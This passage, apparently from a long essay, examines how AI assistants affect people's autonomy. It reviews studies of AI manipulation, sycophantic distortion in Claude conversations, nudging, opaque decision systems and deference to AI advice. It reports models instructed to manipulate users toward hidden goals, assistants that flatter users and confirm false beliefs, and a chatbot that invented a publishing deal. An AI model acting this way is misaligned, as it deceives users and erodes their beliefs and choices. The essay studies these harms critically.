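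An AI assistant can affect the facts, options and values a person reasons from in four ways. It can give her false facts, or true ones that all support the same choice. It can rank her options and leave some out. It can influence her by means other than reasons, such as flattery or fear. Over months, it can also change what she cares about. She can check a fact such as a salary figure with one phone call, but to check a list of options for omissions she needs to know what else exists. If her values have changed, she will use the new ones to judge whether the change was good.

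### Facts and options

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) doubt that an assistant can deceive in the full sense, which requires intending to create a false belief, but its user may still form one. If an assistant invents a salary figure, Ana is misled as badly as she would be by a recruiter's lie.

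True facts can mislead her too. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a fitness assistant that claims to serve the user's health but also works to keep the user engaged with the product. Every tip may be sound, and the user could check them all without discovering why the assistant chose them.

Ranking has a similar problem, because whoever ranks options must first decide what to measure. The assistant can measure pay in money and distance in minutes. It has no number for how Ana's mother would take the news, so the ranking may omit her reaction even though no one decided that it doesn't matter.

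In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested how far one-sided material can change people's opinions and actions. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They then learned more by talking to Gemini 3 Pro or reading cards, both of which always favoured one side, and gave their opinion again. They could also act on it, such as by giving part of their payment to a campaign group.

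Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques to pursue a hidden goal. Others talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to invent facts or deceive. In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, compared with 8.8% of the second model's. Both models shifted opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In the other experiments, the model instructed to manipulate strengthened more beliefs about the investments and reversed more preferences between the supplements than the second model did.

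On public policy, the researchers detected no added effect when appeals to guilt and fear accompanied plain one-sided argument. This is consistent with earlier experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review, including one large set which found that models persuade people mainly by filling their replies with facts. The stakes were small, and the funds and supplements were fictitious, so we can't infer how much an assistant could influence Ana's decision about her life. But the results are a reason to worry about selective information at least as much as flattery.

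### Persuasion, manipulation and nudges

Everyone who gives advice influences somebody, so an objection to influence has to specify which kind is wrong. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes the usual distinction. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, whereas manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. Coercion forcibly restricts the person's options, as a robber with a knife does.

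This line is hard to draw precisely. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a definition that requires manipulation to be covert, but a guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is going on. Some hidden influences also seem harmless. Gabriel and colleagues describe German motorways where lines across the road get closer together before a dangerous stretch, which makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down. They conclude that covertness is common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

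Another proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's rationality. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds counterexamples in both directions. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass rationality. Believing what someone tells us and relying on a good rule of thumb both involve little conscious reasoning, but neither is usually a sign of manipulation.

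Ana may do better to check, as a rougher test, whether the influence would have worked just as well if the job had been a bad one. Evidence about the training passes because it supports moving only if the training exists. Flattery fails because praise for her talent would push her towards almost any job. A selection of facts also fails if it would have favoured the post whatever the full facts were.

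Nudges often fail it too, which helps explain why people disagree about them. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a nudge roughly as an intervention that changes what people do without changing the choices objectively available to them. For example, an employer might enrol all staff in a pension scheme and let them opt out. This default can keep people in a bad scheme for the same reason it keeps them in a good one. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) counts some nudges as well-meant manipulation, including a supermarket's decision to put fruit at eye level, while Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as something separate. Either way, someone defending a nudge has to appeal to its other features, for instance that people can easily undo it and would accept its purpose if they knew it. Fruit at eye level does well by that standard, but a "recommended" label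 on Ana's screen does so only if she can find out what put it there.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish between harm from the process of manipulation and harm from its outcome. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes and bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. But the process matters for autonomy even if flattery leads Ana to take the better job, just as it mattered when she accepted only because she was tired.

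### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show what a model can do when researchers give it a goal. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use by analysing 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on its consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic.

The study looked for three kinds of distortion, which it illustrates with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Reality distortion occurs when the person comes to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, though it is home to endangered species. In value judgement distortion, the person has the facts right but gives in to pressure in the conversation with an AI and ranks economic needs above the forest, against their own values. In action distortion, the person sees the forest accurately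 and values it, but asks an AI to write their public comment, and the comment misstates their position.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, on a four-level scale that starts at "none".

| Kind of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI flatters the user or leaves a minor error standing | The AI backs a questionable belief or gives biased information | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
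| Value judgement | The user occasionally asks its opinion on values | The user regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Action | The user seeks input but keeps authority | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

A small model first removed conversations with little relevance to the question, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations for the three distortions and for four risk factors, such as vulnerability and dependence on the AI, giving 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings matched 74.29% of these labels exactly and were within one level of 96.29%.

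Severe potential for distortion was rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds, value judgement distortion and action distortion, each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Signs that reality distortion had actually happened appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. No cases of actual value judgement distortion were found. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a false belief showed no regret and kept believing it.

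The rates behind these averages differ widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use, the rate was below 1%. A question like Ana's, about a career and a mother, is much closer to relationships and lifestyle than to software development.

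The assistant distorted reality mainly through flattery. It seldom made things up, but it often agreed with what users already suspected, especially about what other people were thinking. Users commonly asked for this agreement and then reasoned further from it. On questions of value, they asked for verdicts on partners and relatives and rarely disputed the answers. Users therefore helped produce the distortion rather than passively suffering it, which makes the authenticity condition harder to apply.

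In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Approval was below average where action distortion had actually happened but above average where reality distortion had, presumably because those users didn't know their new beliefs were false. Training a model to win approval could therefore reward distortion by accident. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

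In the rated sample, potential distortion also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers can't say why. The models changed over that period, but the mix of people who left ratings may have changed too.

Transcripts are weak evidence of what happened to users. Someone who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it, and the researchers could not follow people across conversations, so they think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low. False alarms could also make the figures too high. When an event occurs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, even a very small rate of false alarms can make up much of the count, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule that out. The figures also cover only one company's assistant, running its models from late 2025.

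### Outcomes and capacities

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person's beliefs, value judgements and actions, rather than by what the person is able to do. They do this partly because one transcript can't show whether somebody is losing an ability. They also argue that disempowerment and loss of ability can each occur without the other. The person whose public comment misstated their view could still have written an accurate one. People who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill, but with satellite navigation they are no less able to act on their values.

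This definition leaves out most of the competency condition. Suppose two nurses both end up with accurate beliefs and a job that suits their values. One questioned the AI assistant and would have caught a mistake, while the other accepted everything it said. Judged by outcomes, neither is disempowered, yet only the first was responding to reasons. Conversely, someone who reasons carefully from a newspaper's honest mistake counts as disempowered to the extent that their belief is false, even though they are governing themselves well.

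The severity scale also doesn't quite match the definition. For values and actions, it measures how much the user hands over to the assistant, whether or not the results suit them. Someone who had Claude write all their difficult letters, and was right to be pleased with every one, could still get a high rating. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and compare the assistant to a doctor, who has great power over a patient's choices and usually uses it well. Their main figures are therefore closer to a count of people at risk than a count of people harmed.

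### The appearance of a life choice

Moving to another city might change what Ana wants from her work and how she sees herself as a daughter. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can give people the appearance of making such a choice without the substance. Ji uses three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they face a transformative choice as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. They convert when something moves them into a new outlook, overriding their agency. They drift when they take small steps without noticing that they are committing themselves. The terms describe how people enter a new life, regardless of whether it turns out happily.

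Ji thinks that an assistant can turn "opting" into "converting" or "drifting" while the person still appears to be choosing. The person accepts a path the assistant has ranked, and it feels like their own before they have had time to test it. This is especially misleading when the choice will change the person who makes it. As L. A. Paul has argued, people can't fully judge such a future in advance, because living it may alter what they value. A score or a percentage makes this look like ordinary uncertainty, which better data could reduce. The assistant might predict Ana's salary in five years quite well, but it can't tell her how much she will value that salary by then.

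Ji's two main cases support only part of this. In the first, a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems spent months talking to a chatbot that praised them. It promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and named a place to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the chat and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. In the second case, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, just as AI is disrupting the entry-level jobs it leads to. The chatbot misled the guard with flattery and invented facts, but the student misjudged a changing job market, which could have happened without an assistant. Neither case shows a ranking replacing a person's choice, and Ji doesn't measure how often that happens.

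The argument is more convincing about who is most at risk. An assistant's career advice is one opinion among several for someone who can also consult family, a union and an old teacher, but someone with none of these may rely on it as their main guide to the future and would be harmed most if it were wrong. Ji asks developers and institutions to admit what a prediction cannot settle, to fit advice to people's actual circumstances, and to help them return to paths that earlier advice closed off.

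### Nudging and questioning

Koralus argues that modern life demands more decisions than people can handle, which creates a dilemma about using AI. Those who refuse its help may become ineffective, which he calls a loss of agency. Those who accept it may find that the priorities directing their lives come from somewhere else, which he calls a loss of autonomy. He argues that nudging, which is meant to improve people's choices without forbidding anything, does not resolve the dilemma, because nudges weaken judgement once AI personalises them and spreads them across most of a person's decisions.

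His main reason is that every nudge relies on a model of how the world works, and people whose choices are presented through that model get fewer chances to learn where it is wrong. For example, workers could sensibly give retirement little thought when employers commonly provided final-salary pensions, but that habit became dangerous once the schemes changed. Koralus adds that people discover some of their values by making decisions, so a system that sorts their options in advance may narrow the standards they judge by, including those they would use to judge the system. The public also finds personalised nudges harder to challenge, because each person may get a different one, whereas everybody can see and argue about the same warning label on a fizzy drink.

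Koralus proposes that AI should question people instead of steering them. His example is a hurried customer on a food-delivery app who usually orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would choose the same after long thought. The customer sees a banner with the question "Have you seen what is most popular today?", fears missing out, and orders something else. That choice would not survive reflection. Koralus calls a judgement that would survive the relevant questions an "erotetic equilibrium", and thinks that people own the judgements they reach by seeking such an equilibrium, even when somebody else supplied the questions. A question has to help people reach a view they could keep, which the banner's question did not do. A good philosophy tutor does this by making sure that students have faced the main difficulties, and then letting them disagree with the tutor.

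An assistant of this kind might ask Ana what she would do if the hospital cancelled the training after six months. Her answer would be her own, although the question had not occurred to her. Nobody could bear such questioning about every choice, and Koralus wants people only to respond to questions that arise, not to hunt for all of them. He predicts that nudging by AI will weaken judgement, but he supports this with argument and has no data on people who live with such a system.

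### If something frames every choice

Cass Sunstein, who defends nudges, replies to critics that framing is unavoidable. A pension form has to enrol people by default, leave them out by default, or make them choose, and even a form that makes them choose has to list one option first. An assistant likewise has to put Ana's options in some order. If no presentation is neutral, it seems pointless to criticise AI for not providing one.

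Koralus gives two answers. First, a choice can have a structure that nobody designed. Every city has a layout, but many old cities grew without a planner, and calling their layouts "urban planning" would blur the difference between planned and unplanned ones. Second, the way a choice is framed often has little effect. Researchers struggle to find large framing effects, some effects shrink as people gain experience, and some scholars argue that no evidence for nudges remains after correcting for the tendency to publish only positive results.

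His second answer weakens his own case, because if frames rarely move people, nudges from an AI should rarely move them either. He could reply that AI has far more information about each person and reaches far more decisions, and the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation often moves people more than a card. But then he would be conceding that frames matter. His first answer is better, because a designed frame, unlike the streets of an old town, can serve its designer's interests consistently across millions of users.

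Ji concedes that families, teachers, markets and stories shape everyone's ambitions, but sees a danger in what the paper calls "algorithmic compression". AI can combine scattered influences into a single fast path that looks complete before a person has had time to revise them. Ana's mother, colleagues and ward manager would contradict one another over several weeks, and she would have to work out what she thought, whereas the assistant gives her one ranked list in seconds. The difference is only one of degree, and a daughter with one domineering parent may have had less room to form her own view than Ana. An assistant can also add options, such as a hospital that nobody in the family had heard of.

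Sunstein's point therefore means that people can't reasonably demand a choice with no frame, but they can still demand a frame they can inspect and change. Ana is in a much better position if she can ask what the assistant left out, change the weights, get a second opinion and learn who profits from the ranking. The same applies to an assistant that asks questions instead of ranking options, because whoever picks the questions also frames the choice. Koralus admits that a tutor's own views guide which questions come up. As a safeguard, he proposes that users own and control their systems and decide which communities' questions the systems draw on. This would also improve an assistant that ranks options, because it concerns who holds power over the assistant.

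### When the system decides about you

The hospital may also use AI to sort its applicants. Ana is then a decision subject, the person about whom a decision is made, and the system limits her choices without advising her. Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that such a system can undermine her autonomy even if it is fair and always right.

He calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. Something counts as a cause if changing it, while leaving the other causes alone, would change the outcome or its probability. If better references alone would have improved an applicant's chances, then weak references help explain the rejection. So someone facing an opaque system doesn't know how to affect what it decides.

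Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job. No human panel or rival program would choose better. Applicants can demand a second review by other means, and the government answers for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to aim for higher grades, go on an international exchange or stay in the student union. Without knowing what the career would require, the student also can't sensibly weigh it against starting a family or learning the sitar. People govern their lives partly by preparing for decisions like these, as Bratman's emphasis on plans would lead us to expect, and GOV-1 takes away the information they would use to prepare.

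One objection is that people have always planned around decisions they couldn't fully understand. John Zerilli and colleagues point out that human decision-makers can be just as opaque as machines, yet job applicants still study, gain experience and find good referees. Vaassen answers that applicants need to know which changes to an application would reliably make a difference, not how brains or circuits work. A hiring committee often tells them, for instance by saying that a candidate lacks relevant experience. He holds humans and machines to the same standard, since a committee that kept this information secret would threaten autonomy too. Human explanations can also be wrong. If a committee has a hidden bias against foreign-sounding names, its decisions follow a reliable pattern that none of its members would mention.

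The reply still has some force, because people often manage fairly well without any explanation. They know roughly what other people value, they can ask someone who got the job, and they can apply elsewhere if one committee has strange tastes. GOV-1 makes all of this harder, because it may reward features that everyone would assume were irrelevant, and it decides every government job in the country. Fifty employers, each with its own opaque system, would do less damage to a student's plans. The system's reach seems to matter as much as the fact that it is a machine.

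Testers could find some of the system's dependable patterns without understanding its insides, by varying the inputs and recording the outputs. But they might mistake a correlation for a cause, and the smallest change by the system's measure may not be the easiest for the applicant. To get a mortgage, one person might find it easier to get a better-paid job, and another to move house. Vaassen accepts that openness has drawbacks. If students learned that GOV-1 favours debate clubs, people who wanted only the credential would fill the clubs, and membership would stop being a good sign. If it favoured expensive universities, publishing this would mainly help those who could pay. He therefore defends transparency as a means to autonomy that other goods can sometimes outweigh.

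Even a perfect explanation would help Ana with only part of her problem. She would learn how to become the nurse that the hospital's system selects. But Ji observes that such explanations usually begin after the goal is fixed, so they don't address how she came to want the job.

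## Following an AI's advice and still acting for one's own reasons

Suppose the assistant has given Ana accurate facts and a complete list of hospitals. It recommends that she accept the job, and she does. When her sister asks why, Ana says the assistant told her to. This is deference, which means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons for it. What was Ana's reason for accepting?

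One answer is that Ana had a good reason, though an indirect one. The assistant is usually right about such things, which is a reason to do what it recommends, just as a reliable forecast of rain is a reason to take an umbrella. Philosophers call this a second-order reason because it is a reason about how to treat other reasons. Ana acts for it only if she follows the advice because the assistant is reliable, and not just because she is tired.

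The other answer is that she no longer knows what makes the job worth taking, such as the intensive-care training. If her sister asked what was good about the new post, she would have to look it up.

Both answers can be true at once, and philosophers disagree about how much the lost contact matters.

### Raz on authority

The best-known defence of acting on someone else's judgement is Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, from legal and political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another" and answers that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have.

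The account has three parts, which Raz explains with the example of an arbitrator. Suppose two business partners can't agree how to divide their profits and ask an arbitrator to decide. According to the dependence thesis, the arbitrator should base the ruling on reasons that already apply to the partners, such as how much work each of them did. According to the normal justification thesis, the arbitrator normally has authority over them if they would comply better with those reasons by following the ruling than by working out the answer themselves. According to the pre-emption thesis, the ruling then gives them a pre-emptive reason, which replaces the considerations it already takes into account and is not weighed alongside them. If a partner weighed the hours worked again after the ruling, those hours would count twice and the dispute would start again.

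Raz argues that it can be rational to set aside considerations that one is aware of. He gives the case of a woman who has until midnight to decide on a complicated investment. She is too tired to trust her own judgement, so she turns the investment down without deciding whether it is a good one. Her tiredness is a sensible reason not to act on her own assessment, even though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good.

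Pre-emption also allows people to reject a clearly mistaken ruling without reopening the whole question. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, the total may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong.

A reliable AI could have this kind of authority only if its recommendation rested on Ana's reasons, including the ones about her mother, as the dependence thesis requires. If it used the preferences of an average nurse, or favoured hospitals that pay its developer, it would fail even if its advice happened to be good. The normal justification thesis also requires that Ana do better by following the assistant than by deciding alone. An assistant would plausibly be better than her at working out the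 tax on her new salary, and a record of its past answers could show this, but a record of good advice about where to live is much harder to compile.

Two further conditions in the 2006 article make the answer depend on the subject. First, deciding correctly must be more important than deciding for oneself. That is plainly true of a drug dose, but Ana may reasonably want to choose where she lives even if she chooses slightly worse. Second, people must be able to know that the authority is legitimate, since otherwise they would benefit from following it only by luck. So a well-tested system might have authority over Ana's drug calculations but not over her move.

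Raz was mainly interested in authorities that impose duties, such as governments. An assistant only advises, and Ana wrongs nobody by ignoring it. But his argument for letting a better judge's verdict replace one's own reasons also applies to advice, and Linda Zagzebski has extended it from action to belief.

### Weighing the advice with other evidence

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies that extended argument to AI and then rejects it. Lange argues that a system can be an authority for someone without having beliefs, because authority depends on being much better placed to find the truth. On the view he calls AI Preemptionism, users should let the output of such a system replace their own reasons for or against a claim. The main argument for this view is that when a system has a track record of reliably doing better than the user, combining its output with the user's own evidence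 risks making the result less accurate.

Lange has three objections. First, even an excellent system may not have considered something the user knows, and its general success encourages users to assume that it has. Second, people can become attached to a bad authority, and an AI may not show the hesitation or incoherence that sometimes reveals a bad human one. Third, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no grounds for it.

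He prefers a total-evidence view, on which the output is one reason among the user's others. In practice users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
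- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last situation could easily arise for Ana. If her mother fell last month and Ana never mentioned it, the assistant's recommendation doesn't take the fall into account.

The two views differ less than they seem to. A pre-emptive reason replaces only the considerations it already reflects, so the fall would still count on Raz's account. And when none of the four situations arises, Lange's user defers, just as a pre-emptionist would. They still disagree about a user who has looked at the same facts as the system and reached a different conclusion. Her conclusion should carry some weight on the total-evidence view but none on the pre-emptive view.

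Lange thinks that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. Some medical-imaging systems come close, because they do one narrow job, have gone through rigorous clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results. He also expects professionals who follow his view to keep up their skills, since they have to stay alert for reasons not to defer.

### How often Ana would be right

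Suppose Ana faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clause in a contract would cost her money. She is right 70% of the time, and an AI assistant is right 90% of the time. She gets 900 right if she always follows the assistant, but 700 if she overrides it whenever they disagree, because she then ends up with her own answer every time.

If yes and no are equally likely and Ana's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, weighing the two opinions correctly gives her the same answers as always following the assistant. She and the assistant will disagree on 340 questions, and the assistant will be right on 270 of those, so she would side with it each time. Weighing does change how confident she should be in each answer, from about 79% when they disagree to 95% when they agree. She can use this to decide which answers to check with a phone call.

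So the track-record argument correctly shows that Ana should normally follow the assistant, but it wrongly implies that weighing must make her less accurate. Weighing can even make her more accurate if she knows that she is right more than 90% of the time on some kinds of question, perhaps those about how hospital wards run.

Otherwise, to beat 90% she needs some sign of which answers are wrong. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems usually give no such sign. By contrast, someone who picks up a damaged shovel can see and feel that something is wrong with it. Radiologists learn what spoils an MRI scan, and pause the machine if the patient stops holding their breath. Pilots memorise what to do when each warning light comes on. After the Boeing 737 Max crashes, people treated the lack of proper warning and training as a serious design error.

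AI systems also fail in systematic ways. They are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and an image classifier that relies on colour may mistake another bright yellow object for a banana. But users generally can't see which patterns a system relies on or whether a new case is unlike its training data. Confidence scores help only partly, because tiny changes to an input can produce a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

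Buijsman and colleagues connect this to metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Doubt normally prompts people to slow down and check. Without signs that a system is failing, people feel doubt at the wrong times and rely on the system too much or too little. Buijsman and colleagues count this as a loss of competence, and so of autonomy, because users can't tell when their decisions are serving their own values. Patients can rarely tell when a doctor is wrong either, but they have second opinions, licensing bodies and complaints procedures to make up for it, and Ana would need something similar.

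If Ana's assistant has a warning light that comes on for half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, the light flags 50 wrong answers and 45 right ones in 1,000. Ana decides those 95 questions herself and gets 70% of them right, or 66.5 on average. She accepts the other 905 answers, of which 855 are right. Her total is 921.5, or 92.15%, so even with an imperfect warning, Ana does better using the assistant than either would alone.

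This result assumes that Ana is as good at the flagged questions as at the rest, which is doubtful, because questions the assistant gets wrong may be hard for her too. If she got only 40% of the flagged questions right, her total would fall to 89.3%, and she would have done better to ignore the light. The light helps her only if she gets more than about 47% of them right, which is the assistant's own rate on those questions. False alarms can also make the light worse than no light. If Ana got 70% of the flagged questions right, this would happen once the light came on for more than about 13% of the assistant's right answers.

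Accuracy is also an incomplete measure. Counting correct answers treats a fatal dose and a missed discount as equal mistakes. It assumes Ana's own skill stays at 70%, though years of following the assistant might lower it. It also assumes that every question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on her, which is true of questions about contract clauses but much less clearly true of whether to move away from her mother. And she could score 90% without understanding any of the answers, so a high score doesn't show whether she acted for reasons she understood.

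### The duty to evaluate advice

Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, holds that people who decide with the help of AI have an obligation to evaluate its output as a reason for action. In her example, you are deciding whether to adopt an animal you can't see, which you want if it is a dog but which might be a wolf. A program uses a photo to estimate the percentage chance that it is a dog. You know that the program has a high success rate, but you don't know that it recognises wolves by the snow behind them, which appeared in every wolf photo used to build it. It could easily mistake a wolf on a lawn for a dog.

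Much of the debate about responsibility for AI concerns who is to blame after harm has occurred, such as when the wolf has bitten someone. Babushkina asks what you should do before you decide. You have a good reason to adopt the animal only if you have a good reason to believe that it is a dog, and your only evidence is the program's output. So you have to ask whether that output is a good reason to believe it. If it isn't, you don't yet know enough to decide, and you should look for confirmation or admit that you are risking other people's safety. Afterwards, you would have to explain why you thought the animal was a dog, not just say that you thought so.

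She also wants people to do the right thing for the right reason. If the animal turns out to be a dog, the adoption goes well, but you still had a bad reason for believing it was a dog.

Babushkina concludes that nobody should use AI in a decision without another way to check the truth, partly because such systems fit information to patterns and do not aim at truth. This seems too strong. A thermometer doesn't aim at truth either, but a nurse can rely on one if its readings follow the patient's temperature and she has reason to think they do. The wolf example shows that success on one set of photos is weak evidence of success on a different set, which is why Lange tells users to check whether a question falls within a system's domain.

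On a more moderate reading, the duty is compatible with deference. Ana need not repeat the assistant's comparison of pension schemes. She can meet the duty by checking whether the assistant is reliable in her case, for instance whether it is good at such comparisons and whether her situation is unusual, and by checking more carefully when more depends on the answer.

### Deference about right and wrong

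Part of Ana's question is moral. Suppose she asks whether it would be wrong to leave her mother, the assistant says it wouldn't, and she believes this only because the assistant said it.

Few people object to taking a physicist's word that there are more than four phases of matter. Yet *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) notes that it seems odd to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Philosophers have offered several explanations. Alison Hills emphasises moral understanding, which includes being able to say why an act is wrong and to recognise the same feature in a new case. If Ana took the verdict on trust, she wouldn't know whether it would still hold if her mother fell ill. Others object that moral deference is inauthentic, stunts moral growth or falls short of virtue.

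These explanations fit the difference between morality and physics quite well. A true belief about phases of matter is enough for most purposes, but in moral matters we also want people to respond to what makes an act right. If Ana phones her mother every Sunday only because an assistant told her that daughters should, her mother could fairly feel that something is missing.

It is also hard to check whether a moral adviser is reliable. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when astronomers predict it, but no comparable test identifies good moral advisers, and professional ethicists disagree with one another. A figure like the 90% in the example above would have no clear meaning for moral advice. Landes and colleagues add that deferring to language models is especially inappropriate because statistical patterns, rather than any concern for truth, drive their answers. The thermometer example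 is a reply to that argument too, but it does not help with the checking problem, because we have other ways to find out whether a thermometer works.

The alternative to deferring to an adviser is to let the adviser show you the reasons. Landes and colleagues imagine a friend who tells you not to buy a flashy mountain bike. You may doubt that your friend knows much about your taste in bikes. But the friend reminds you that you only want it for riding five flat, paved miles to work, and you see for yourself that it would be a poor choice. It then no longer matters how reliable your friend is. An assistant can help in the same way, for instance by pointing out that Ana's mother has never actually asked her to stay. People can also combine the two approaches, giving some weight to the reasons they see and some to the adviser's judgment.

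The strongest case for deferring to someone else's moral judgement is that our own mistakes can harm other people. David Enoch argues that if I rely on my own moral judgement when someone else's is better, I knowingly run a greater risk of wronging others. He uses himself as an example, because he has tended to support his country's wars when they began and regret it later, while a friend has judged them better from the start. If he insisted on his own judgement the next time, his moral independence would put other people at greater risk. A person can defer in this way out of moral concern, because they care about doing right and know their own weaknesses.

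This argument is convincing when the harm would fall on others and there is no time to reach an understanding of one's own. Deference is then better than a greater risk of doing wrong, though still not ideal. The argument also requires good grounds for thinking that the adviser judges better than one does oneself, which Enoch has from watching his friend over many years. Ana would need similar grounds for trusting her assistant about what daughters owe their mothers. She can also get evidence that the assistant lacks by asking her mother.

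Landes and colleagues tested whether people who change their minds after AI moral advice are weighing its reasons or deferring to it. In one study, 663 people in Britain considered dilemmas such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, as promised, or to a stranger online for $300. An AI adviser then recommended the selfish option. Some participants saw good reasons for it, some saw only a restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, for example that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale. Good reasons made no significant difference to this shift, while absurd ones moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer as long as the advice seems good enough.

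Another of their experiments fits less well with the idea that people defer to an adviser because it is reliable. Some of its 490 participants first watched the AI give useless advice, such as holding daily interpretive dance sessions to fix a group project. They rated it much less trustworthy than other participants rated a helpful version, but its later moral advice influenced them about as much as the helpful version's advice influenced the others. They seem to have rejected clear mistakes, as Raz allows, without using the adviser's record to decide how much to rely on it.

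Other interpretations are possible. Everyone already knew that $300 is more than $200, so the "good reasons" may have added little. The recommendation may also have given people permission to choose what they already half wanted.

### Following advice that is wrong

When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure how often people follow bad advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions, and about two thirds of them could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting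 wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

Participants who had the assistant consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people working alone.

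Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates how much the assistant changed, because the wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. We also can't tell from these figures which people didn't think and which thought and found the explanation plausible. Nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn how often the assistant was wrong.

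In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often. This supports the claim by Buijsman and colleagues that people need signals of failure, but because the same participants received both feedback and money, it's unclear how much each contributed. Even with both, participants who consulted the assistant followed most of its wrong answers.

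In these puzzles only the answer matters. Ana, however, might agree with the assistant's recommendation but reject its reasons, for instance if it told her to take the job for the prestige. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues tested whether people prefer to agree with an AI's recommendation or with its reasons. They gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values and used the results to build three AI advisers for each person. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person valued less. The third reasoned from the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

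One of the eight dilemmas was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation. The third adviser recommended that someone who valued kindness above achievement stay at home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

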